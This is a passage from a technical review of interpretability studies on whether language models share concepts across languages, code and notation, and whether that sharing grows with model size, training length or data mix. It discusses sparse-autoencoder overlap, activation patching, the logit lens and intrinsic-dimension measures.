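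Overlap between unrelated sentences, the baseline, also fell, which complicates this. For Serbian in Latin script, the gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences grew from 0.10 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the largest. For English, the gap was 0.28 in both models and hardly changed at the sizes in between. If size made representations more abstract in general, the English gap should have grown too. A simpler explanation is that the small models handled English reasonably well and Serbian badly, and the larger ones were better at Serbian.

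The study covers one language and only 30 sets of sentences. Karne did not control for how much text each model was trained on.

### Prose, code and mathematical notation

Computer code should be a harder test than French and Serbian, because those are both human languages with similar kinds of words and grammar. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote out 18 reasoning concepts in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. One concept was the inference from "if it rains then the ground is wet" and "it rains" to "the ground is wet". They used three examples of each concept in each form, for a total of 324 texts.

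They used RSA to correlate each model's distances between texts with two idealised patterns. In one pattern, texts are close only if they express the same concept, and in the other, only if they have the same form. They also trained probes to recognise the concept in one form and tested them on another, where random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The table gives the highest correlation across layers.

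| Model | Parameters | Correlation with concept | Correlation with form | Probe accuracy on a new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 0.10 | 0.43 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.15 | 0.49 | 60% |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.20 | 0.53 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 54% |

Every model organised the texts mainly by form. Yuan and Su write that the concept signal grows faster with scale. It doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, but the correlation with form rose by the same amount, 0.10. The largest model did not have the strongest concept signal, and the two 7-billion-parameter models differed from each other more than the two sizes of Qwen did. GPT-2 XL, at the low end, dates from 2019 and is weaker than the others for many reasons besides its size.

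The probe results are well above chance, but they may partly reflect details that the forms share, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem, which can be the same in prose, code and notation. Yuan and Su also report that CKA between forms was higher in the larger models. However, they used only 54 texts per form, and the layers were 1,600 to 4,096 neurons wide. With so few texts relative to neurons, ordinary linear CKA rises with width even for unrelated data, so the higher scores are weak evidence that larger models represent the forms more similarly.

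Yuan and Su's better evidence for a shared code comes from a small part of the activation space. They averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and examples, then kept the ten directions along which these averages varied most. Within those ten dimensions, the correlation with concept was 0.32 to 0.37, and the correlation with form was 0.12 for GPT-2 XL and below 0.06 for the other models. The method itself produces some of this improvement, because it picks directions that separate the concepts. But when they chose the directions using only half of the concepts, the correlation for the other half was still about 0.3. So these models have a code that works across formats, but it takes up a small part of a space organised mostly by format.

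Code remained the exception. When Yuan and Su replaced a model's activation for a text in mathematical notation with its activation for the English version, 65–73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. For code, only 16–22% did. The gap was no smaller in the larger models and, if anything, was widest in Llama 3.1. Yuan and Su think the important difference is that prose and mathematics describe an inference, whereas code gives instructions for carrying it out.

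### Differences between model families

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models of similar size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in six languages. They trained their own sparse autoencoders, which keep exactly 128 features active at a time, and measured what share of the 128 was the same when a model solved a problem in two languages. The results varied enormously:

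- Gemma 3 4B shared 87–96% of its active features, depending on the layer.
- The two Qwen3 models shared 11–16% in the earliest layers tested and 51–62% in the last.
- Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, shared 1–17%.
- Llama 3.2 3B shared only 4–6%.

The two Qwen3 models are the only pair that differ mainly in size. Their curves were very similar, though the 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked slightly higher (62%) than the 4-billion-parameter one (51%). By contrast, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the features associated with toxic text in different languages overlapped somewhat more in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 1.7B. In both models, the overlap was much weaker for distantly related languages.

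Gemma's high figure is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it looks. In one control, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features with values from a different problem. In the Gemma layer they tested, this disrupted the output no more than using values from the same problem in another language. They explain that Gemma shares about 90% of its active features whatever the problem is, so most of the sharing cannot depend on what a particular problem means. Across all five models, the most consistently shared features responded to things like sentence-ending punctuation or the phrase that introduces an answer.

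Karne's results for the same size of Gemma 3 were very different. Unrelated Serbian sentences had an overlap of 0.25, whereas two sets that share 90% of their features have an overlap of about 0.82. The texts differed, and worked solutions to mathematics problems resemble one another more than random sentences do. The autoencoders also differed, so it makes little sense to compare raw percentages between studies.

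Bogdanov and Huang also trained autoencoders with an extra objective that rewarded similar features for the same problem in different languages. This raised CKA between languages in nearly every layer, by up to 0.67 in Llama. Yet in 10 of the 17 Llama layers tested, swapping shared feature values between languages disrupted the output more than with ordinary autoencoders. Similar feature activity across languages is therefore not enough to show that a model can use those features interchangeably.

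### What else affects sharing

#### The mix of languages in the training data

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues varied the mix directly. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026), they trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. For each transcoder feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

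score = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. The score is 0 for a feature active in one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, so a dominant language is not necessary for shared middle layers. However, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the proportion of English increased.

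The pattern was missing in a model with only four layers and about 69 million parameters. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the small model was also trained on short, simple stories instead of web text, and its four layers leave little room for a distinct middle section. The score also has a limitation, since a feature that responds to commas would count as fully multilingual.

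#### The length of training

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed individual models through training, so model size stayed constant. They used a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary of features for several snapshots of a model. This let them recognise the same feature in different snapshots. One of the models was a 1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, trained on text in many languages.

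After training on 6 billion tokens, BLOOM still had many features specific to one language, such as one that responded to the main verb in English sentences. Many of the features it shared between languages responded to punctuation. With more training, single-language features merged into shared ones. For each language, the researchers picked the ten features that most influenced whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. These sets overlapped much more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, especially for languages in Latin script, although the model's accuracy was about the same at both points. A model can therefore come to share more features across languages without getting bigger or improving at the task.

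Hindi and Arabic gained less. Bayazit and colleagues found that most of the features Hindi shared with other languages responded to punctuation or parentheses. This may not be a failure of abstraction, because Hindi verbs sometimes agree with the object instead of the subject, and a model that used exactly the same features for Hindi and English agreement would ignore that difference.

#### The grammatical concept

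Some concepts also have more features in common across languages than others. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B in 23 languages. They trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as tense in German, then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. Overlap was greater for concepts that many languages mark, such as singular and plural. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

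They then removed features from Llama 3's activations to see which ones the probes depended on. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. A small number of very general features carried most of the information the probes used, though this does not show that the model relies on them in the same way.

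The overlap was similar in both models, even though Llama 3 had learned mostly from English and Aya was designed for all 23 languages. This supports the finding that a balanced mix of languages is not essential. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders may have missed features absent from English.

Brinkmann and colleagues' figure of up to 50% is much higher than the 4–6% that Bogdanov and Huang found in a smaller Llama model. Brinkmann and colleagues counted only the features most relevant to one grammatical concept, while Bogdanov and Huang counted every feature active at a given point in a long solution. A model could easily share half of its features for the plural and still share few of its features overall.

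### Features and associations that depend on the language

Even a model that represents meaning the same way in every language needs some features that track which language it is reading or writing. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for such language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. Out of about two million features, they identified 540 as specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

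The count of 540 understates how common language-specific features are. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in its language, and no more than half as often in any other. This excludes narrower features, such as one for a French idiom. The features that did qualify are active often, and Harrasse and colleagues found some in their own models that were active on 50–100% of tokens in the feature's language.

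*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the idea of a neutral shared code. It tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. A model that had also learned Chinese, for example, might place "wedding dress" closer to "red" than an English-only model would. The researchers trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, using the same design, tokenizer and training procedure. Some learned only English, while others also learned one of eight other languages.

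To compare two models, the researchers rotated one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 different English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red–white or sacred–secular. Two English-only models with different random starting points also disagree a little, so they subtracted that amount.

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than English-only models differed from each other by chance. This was true when both models were trained on the same amount of English, when they were trained for the same number of steps, and when they were trained on different English documents. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers.

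The middle layers are also where languages share the most features. If "wedding dress" has the same features in English and Chinese, associations learned from Chinese text should also affect the English concept. The result is therefore compatible with languages sharing features inside each model. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that these features are the same whichever languages a model learns, as we would expect if models converged on a single representation of reality.

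The size of the shift is hard to judge. Each concept's 25 nearest neighbours differed only slightly more than between two English-only models (by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016), so the second language mostly moved concepts along the chosen contrasts without changing which concepts were close together. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only one model for each bilingual condition. They tested a single small model size, so they could not tell whether a larger model would keep its English concepts more stable.

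The training language has a similar influence on models that are each trained on one language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, an English model trained on 1,000 megabytes of text agreed much more with an English model trained on 100 megabytes than with a model trained on 100 megabytes of any other language.

### How far the evidence isolates size

Karne's study covers the widest range of sizes, a hundredfold, and its trend across scripts is regular enough to take seriously. But it cannot separate the effect of size from that of how well each model had learned Serbian. The Qwen3 comparisons kept the model family constant and found little or no effect, although they covered a much narrower range of sizes. BLOOM's features became more shared during training while its size stayed the same. If a developer also trains its larger models for longer, the extra training could therefore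 explain part of the apparent effect of size.

A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same multilingual text. It would use the same autoencoder settings for each, subtract the feature overlap between unrelated texts, and compare the models at points where they predict each language equally well. If the larger models still shared more features across languages, differences in training data or in fluency in the weaker languages could not explain the result.

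Behavioural evidence makes it plausible that larger models share more features across languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tested how well models can use knowledge from one language in another, with questions about films, sports and music. Larger models did better in every model family, but the gains shrank as models grew, and scores on the music questions hardly depended on size. More shared features could produce this improvement, but so could better knowledge of each language separately.

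## Experiments that edit or transplant representations

Shared features and successful probes don't show whether a model uses the information they reveal. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each word, one for size and one for language, and the next layer reads only the size. A probe could recover the language perfectly, and the language numbers could match exactly in two models, but changing them would not affect the output.

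Researchers test for such effects by intervening on a model's activations. In activation patching, they run the model on a source text and save the activation vector at one layer and token. They then run it on a target text, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the later layers run as usual. For example, the source text might be about books and the target text about lemons. If the model now outputs "book", the saved vector held the concept in a form that the later layers could use. Steering, a related method, adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it.

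A successful edit shows that a representation is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", so changing this intermediate step was enough to change the answer. But they also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

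### The antonym circuit

Lindsey and colleagues divide the question about the opposite of "small" into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the word "small") and the language of the answer. They could change each part separately, and features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. Both results are expected if Haiku uses the same mechanism to answer in all three languages.

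| Part changed | Where its features are | What replaced them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, at the last token | Features that detect a different language | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

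To change the operation, the researchers used synonym features at six times their natural strength, although the model already switched from antonyms to synonyms at about four times. Activations this strong would hardly ever occur on ordinary text. Such high strengths may have been needed because the transcoder captured only part of the antonym computation and the rest still favoured "large". The better evidence for a shared operation is that the switch came at about the same strength in all three languages. If French and Chinese had separate antonym routines, the English features would probably need to be stronger to cause the switch in those languages.

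The three circuits are also less alike than the edits suggest, since only 10 of the 27 multilingual features appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a feature that falls just below the cut-off in one language disappears from that language's graph. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace how the antonym features lead to "large". These features seem to change which earlier tokens the model draws information from, which the method treats as fixed.

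Arithmetic gives clearer evidence that the model reuses a mechanism. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 becomes active. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The edit altered a calculation in a text that contains no written sum. However, the addition circuit estimates the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths and then combines them, so it is not a simple general procedure.

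These are selected successes from one model, so they show that shared mechanisms exist without showing how common they are.

### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used word translation for a more systematic test in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and asked it to translate a sixth word. In one pair of prompts, the source prompt asked for a translation of "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt asked for a translation of "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

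When the researchers copied it at any of the first 12 layers, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". At the next few layers, it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 onwards, "libro", the Italian for "book". The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and for a few layers the researchers could change the language without changing the concept. The order may depend on the task, since they mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite.

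This result is also compatible with a separate translation routine for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from several language pairs and inserted the average into a prompt with different languages. If each vector is roughly the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging preserves the concept and blurs the language. If the two are inseparable, the average should not represent the concept clearly. The average improved the model's translations, and the model could even write a definition of the averaged concept. This supports a shared component that the model can use, although each vector may still contain much language-specific information.

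### Whether models work in English inside

A representation shared across languages can still favor one of them. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of English in the middle layers of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities using the step normally applied to the last layer's vector. In one task, the model translated words into Chinese. For roughly the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word then became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

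Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English" because it was trained on so much English. They did not conclude that it translates into English and back, because most of each middle-layer vector lay in directions that hardly affect the next token, which the logit lens does not reveal.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger view that models make their main choices of meaning in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2 27B, which was trained mainly on English. It usually appeared for nouns and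 verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B it rarely appeared for grammatical words.

Schut and colleagues also intervened by adding a steering vector for a topic, such as animals, while the model wrote a sentence. Vectors computed from English text generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. However, if a model knows English best, English text may give it the clearest examples of a concept, so an English vector could be a better estimate of a language-neutral one. In another experiment, they blended the vectors for the same fact in two languages, and the model's accuracy stayed roughly between its accuracies in those languages, which favours a shared code.

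Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position. They think Haiku's middle-layer features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. These features connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages. The model also has features that suppress "large" in favour of its equivalents in other languages. An English opening quotation mark suppresses those features, which allows the model to output "large".

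How much a model appears to rely on English depends partly on the method used to measure it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations, with up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. A version that first learns to correct for differences between layers gave more weight to the languages of the task, as did a method that ignores output words and finds which language's cluster of activations is closest to a vector. The methods disagreed most on moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. None of these methods is neutral. The logit lens detects only what resembles an output word, while the corrected version learns to predict the final output and so could erase a real English stage, as Wendler and colleagues had warned.

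*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) provides evidence on whether English acts as a default. It reports that edits to the activations at one layer switched 76–97% of outputs to English, while similar edits at the same layer aimed at a closely related language had almost no effect. Edits built from small sets of autoencoder features also failed, switching at most 5% of outputs. In Haiku, however, replacing a group of features was enough to change the language, so how compactly a model stores the output language may depend on the model or on the tool used.

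The evidence fits a shared code that lies closer to English in models trained mostly on English. Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers in a model trained without English, so a shared code doesn't require it. There is also little sign that model size determines the bias toward English. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may pass through English more often because they have less capacity, but in their results Aya did so less than Llama, which has twice as many parameters. Wendler and colleagues found a consistent pattern across the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

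### Shared concepts during EuroLLM's training

A model might first learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages. They used the averaging method from the Llama 2 experiments with 256 pairs of nouns.

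In one example, the researchers averaged the model's activations for "mill" in prompts that translated it from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They inserted the average into a prompt asking for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". The intervention succeeded if the model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill". For comparison, they asked the model to translate the Estonian word for "mill" into French without inserting anything. They scored whole words because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", can share a first token.

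For most language pairs, the inserted average worked about as well as ordinary translation or better, even in early snapshots. A long period in which each language has its own concepts therefore seems unlikely, at least for the languages in the training data. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian.

The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether models' internal concepts are English. Körner and colleagues repeated it with activations from a task in which the model only copied English words. These worked best at first for output in English, but for Chinese and Russian they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. If EuroLLM's internal concepts were simply English ones, the English activations should have had an advantage in Chinese and Russian too. English made up between a third and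 a half of EuroLLM's training text, a smaller share than in Llama 2's, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier studies.

Native speakers then checked all of the English and Chinese outputs by hand, along with the Russian outputs for 111 concepts. They marked each answer as correct, a synonym, a broader or narrower term, a related concept, or wrong. Partly correct answers, such as "dress" for "skirt", were more common than completely wrong ones. The inserted vectors often carried the general meaning even when the model missed the exact word.

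Some of the improvement in translation scores came from changes that don't necessarily make the model better at translation. The French word "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". Without the intervention, EuroLLM translated it as "avocado", which the dataset counted as wrong. With the intervention, it translated the word as "attorney", probably because the other languages in the average don't use one word for both. The model also originally copied the French word "tour" unchanged into English, but translated it as "tower" after the intervention. The improved score is therefore weaker evidence of the quality of the shared concept, though the model still had to be able to interpret the averaged vectors. For the rarest words, the intervention produced more errors than ordinary translation from French and Spanish, so the shared concepts were less reliable there.

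EuroLLM's size stayed the same, so these results show the effect of training rather than model size. Accuracy rose further in the last tenth of training, when the developers added translations that matched several languages directly instead of mostly pairing each with English. But they also added more high-quality text then, so the translations may not be the only cause.

### Facts carried between single-language models

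A model trained on many languages might develop shared concepts because all its languages pass through the same parameters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* removes this explanation by comparing models that were each trained on one language. The main experiments used nine Goldfish models with 125 million parameters each. A check found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training text.

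The researchers gave the models translations of the same sentences. CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 across the 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences. Rescaling the score so that 0.17 counts as zero gives about 0.73, so the artefacts that inflate CKA cannot explain most of the agreement. Individual words matched between translations agreed much less than whole sentences, with a CKA of 0.38, compared with 0.03 when shuffled.

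They then looked for a single rotation that would map one model's vectors onto another's, using about 4,000 translated sentences for each pair. A rotation preserves distances, so it can succeed only if the two models already arrange their vectors similarly. On new sentences, the rotated vector's nearest neighbour was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation. More flexible mappings reproduced the vectors more accurately but found the correct translation only about 81% of the time.

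For the causal test, the English model read a sentence such as "The capital of France is", and the researchers saved its activations at "France". They rotated these activations and inserted them into the German model at the name of a different country. This raised the German model's probability for France's capital in 85% of 870 cases. Activations from the German model, which needed no rotation, did so in 98%. Random vectors with the same overall statistics succeeded in about 50%, and unrotated English activations did worse than the random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for the target model's own activations.

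These rates count any rise in the probability of the transplanted answer as a success, even from one in a million to two in a million, although the paper says that the intervention "flips" the prediction. The probability of the original answer can rise too. The researchers excluded a more flexible mapping because it raised the probability of both capitals, often more for the original country's. They also chose the intervention's starting layer separately for each target language to maximise the effect. With a fixed starting layer, the English-to-German rate for capitals was about 80%, and the results for other kinds of facts varied widely.

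| Fact | Cases | German model's own activations | Rotated English activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work to author | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

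The random baseline ranges from 5% to 64%, so a success rate means little without it. The rotated activations beat the baseline for every kind of fact, and did so clearly for the four kinds with the most cases. The researchers fitted the rotation to whole sentences from other sources and never adjusted it for this task. It still transferred some factual content, which is the study's most impressive result and supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis more directly than a similarity score could.

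The study provides less evidence about scale. Agreement rose with the amount of training text, but model size also increased between 10 and 100 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes had 125 million. Agreement also rose with more text at each model size, which can only be an effect of data or longer training. Five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 when shuffled. These models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, and the researchers did not test the rotation or the transfer of facts on them.

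### Information a model does not act on

Conversely, a probe can find information that the model does not use. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) tested eight language models on technical drawings written as lists of lines, circles and their coordinates. The task was to identify the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. They scored the answers by F1 averaged over the options. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would give about 0.125.

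Linear probes trained on the models' activations scored 0.68–0.73. Asking the models directly, without further training, gave scores of only 0.03–0.34. Mistral 7B chose the same option 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences for particular options raised the range to 0.14–0.38, still far below the probes' scores.

The gap doesn't mean that the models computed the relations without using them, because the probes may have done part of the computation. Probes on untrained networks with random weights already scored 0.48–0.55, and a conventional classifier given only the coordinates reached about 0.70 with enough examples, so much of what the probes found was available in the input. Training did make the relations easier to decode.

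Liang and colleagues' interventions gave mixed results. They added noise to one element of a drawing, then restored its original activations at a later layer. At layer 4, this recovered the probe's original prediction in 75–84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. This test measured only the probe's prediction. When they tried to steer the models' own answers from "no constraint" to "parallel", at most 7% switched, no more than with random directions. Brief further training on 400 examples raised three models' own scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. That training may have connected existing information to the output or taught the models something new.

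Across the four sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, the probe's score rose only slightly, from 0.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7 billion. The models' own answers scored 0.10 or less up to 3 billion parameters, then 0.26 at 7 billion. For this task, size seems to have affected how the models used the information more than how easily a probe could read it. This result may not hold more widely, because it comes from one model family and one way of asking the question.

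### Interventions at different sizes

Few researchers have repeated an intervention across model sizes. Anthropic found more feature overlap between languages in Haiku than in a smaller model, but it ran its antonym edits only on Haiku. Körner and colleagues checked their results on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which differ from EuroLLM in many ways besides size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) covers seven models from about 1 to 27 billion parameters, but it studies control over the output language, which could work without any concepts shared between languages.

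Dumas and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of model size. They repeated the averaging experiment on models ranging from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B and found that it worked in all of them, so usable shared concepts are not limited to very large models. Llama 2 7B and 70B are the most informative pair because they belong to the same family and were trained on the same text. Both could use a concept averaged over languages, but this doesn't show that the larger model's concepts were more fully shared. Showing that would require the transplanted concepts to work better in the larger model relative to its ordinary translations, including for rare words and distant languages, where the small EuroLLM performed worst.

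## Compression, dimensionality and human categories

Researchers can also study the shape of a model's activations without changing them. They count how many dimensions the activations use, and check how that number changes as a model learns or as models get larger. This measures compactness, one of the five senses of coherence.

There are two conflicting views about how many dimensions a good representation should have. One is that a good representation is compressed. The concept "bird" sums up thousands of species, and a model that has found the few factors behind its data should need few dimensions. The argument that training favours simple solutions also supports this view. The other view is that compression discards the distinctions that make concepts useful, such as the one between a robin and a penguin.

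### The price of compression

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, makes this trade-off precise. Let R be the number of bits needed to record a compressed version of an item, and D the average error from using that version in place of the original. The best code minimises

R + λD

where λ sets how much an error costs in bits. Recording which of eight birds someone saw takes three bits. Recording only whether it was one of four songbirds or one of four seabirds takes one bit, but then every songbird counts as an average songbird.

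The information bottleneck, a later version of the theory, replaces the error with something to predict. If Z is the compressed version of X, and Y is what we want to predict from it, the best Z minimises

I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, and β sets how much the prediction matters. If Y is whether the bird can fly, the code can merge robins with sparrows but has to keep penguins apart. If Y is the bird's song, it has to keep robins and sparrows apart too. The right amount of compression therefore depends on Y. For a language model, Y is the next token. Almost any distinction matters somewhere in a large collection of text, so a model that predicts well can't discard very much.

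### Ways to count dimensions

The simplest counts are linear. For a set of inputs, one finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary and the share of the total variance that lies along each. This list of shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, is the spectrum. The effective rank is the exponential of its entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For the spectrum (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.94, so the effective rank is about 2.6. Two other common counts are the participation ratio, which is 1/Σ pᵢ², and the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance.

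| Spectrum | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three counts give different results for the spectrum in the middle row. It is less compact than the first spectrum by effective rank, slightly more compact than the first by participation ratio, and no more compact than the third by the 99% count.

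Spectral decay describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the variance along the i-th direction in language models is roughly proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger α means a more compressed representation. Unlike effective rank, which can be as high as the layer's width, α does not depend on width.

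Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a shape, even a curved one. Points on a circle take up two linear dimensions, but one number, the angle, locates each point, so their intrinsic dimension is one. Researchers estimate it from the distances between close neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so a point's two nearest neighbours are at more similar distances when d is large. For evenly scattered points, the median ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest is 2 to the power 1/d, which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. The TwoNN estimator finds the d that best fits these ratios. A later method, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbours because noise can distort the estimate at very short distances.

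### Expansion in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that the most abstract layers of language models tend to have high intrinsic dimension, whereas they should have the lowest if abstraction were a kind of compression. They measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), using passages about 20 words long from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. Each layer was 4,096 numbers wide, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, so by this measure the models compress text greatly. Within that low range, it rose to a clear peak in the middle layers and then fell. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer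 17 to layer 23.

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on each layer. Probes for surface properties, such as the length of a sentence or the presence of a particular word, became less accurate as the dimension rose. Probes for grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order or one word made no sense in its sentence, were at or near their most accurate within the peak. So were classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. The peak shrank greatly when the researchers shuffled the text's words, and it was absent in untrained models, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

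Different models also had similar representations at their peaks. The researchers found each passage's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how close that neighbour ranked in another. Pythia and OPT had the highest dimensions, and their neighbours predicted those in the other models better than the reverse. This suggests that the higher-dimensional representations contained most of the information in the others, plus some that the others lacked.

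The probes for grammar and meaning stayed about as accurate in later layers, where the dimension was lower, so the expansion does not show that abstract information needs many dimensions. The model seems to build its analysis of the text around the peak and keep the results in fewer dimensions in later layers. Valeriani and colleagues had earlier located the most important information about meaning in a phase of falling dimension. Cheng and colleagues think the two results may differ because the earlier study averaged over all tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier works only if inputs of the same kind already lie close together, so it may detect a later stage of organisation than a trained probe does.

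Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak earlier (the rank correlation between its onset and prediction error was 0.65). Their peaks may also have been higher, but the correlation between peak height and prediction error (−0.46) was not statistically significant. Both figures come from only 15 combinations of five models and three text collections.

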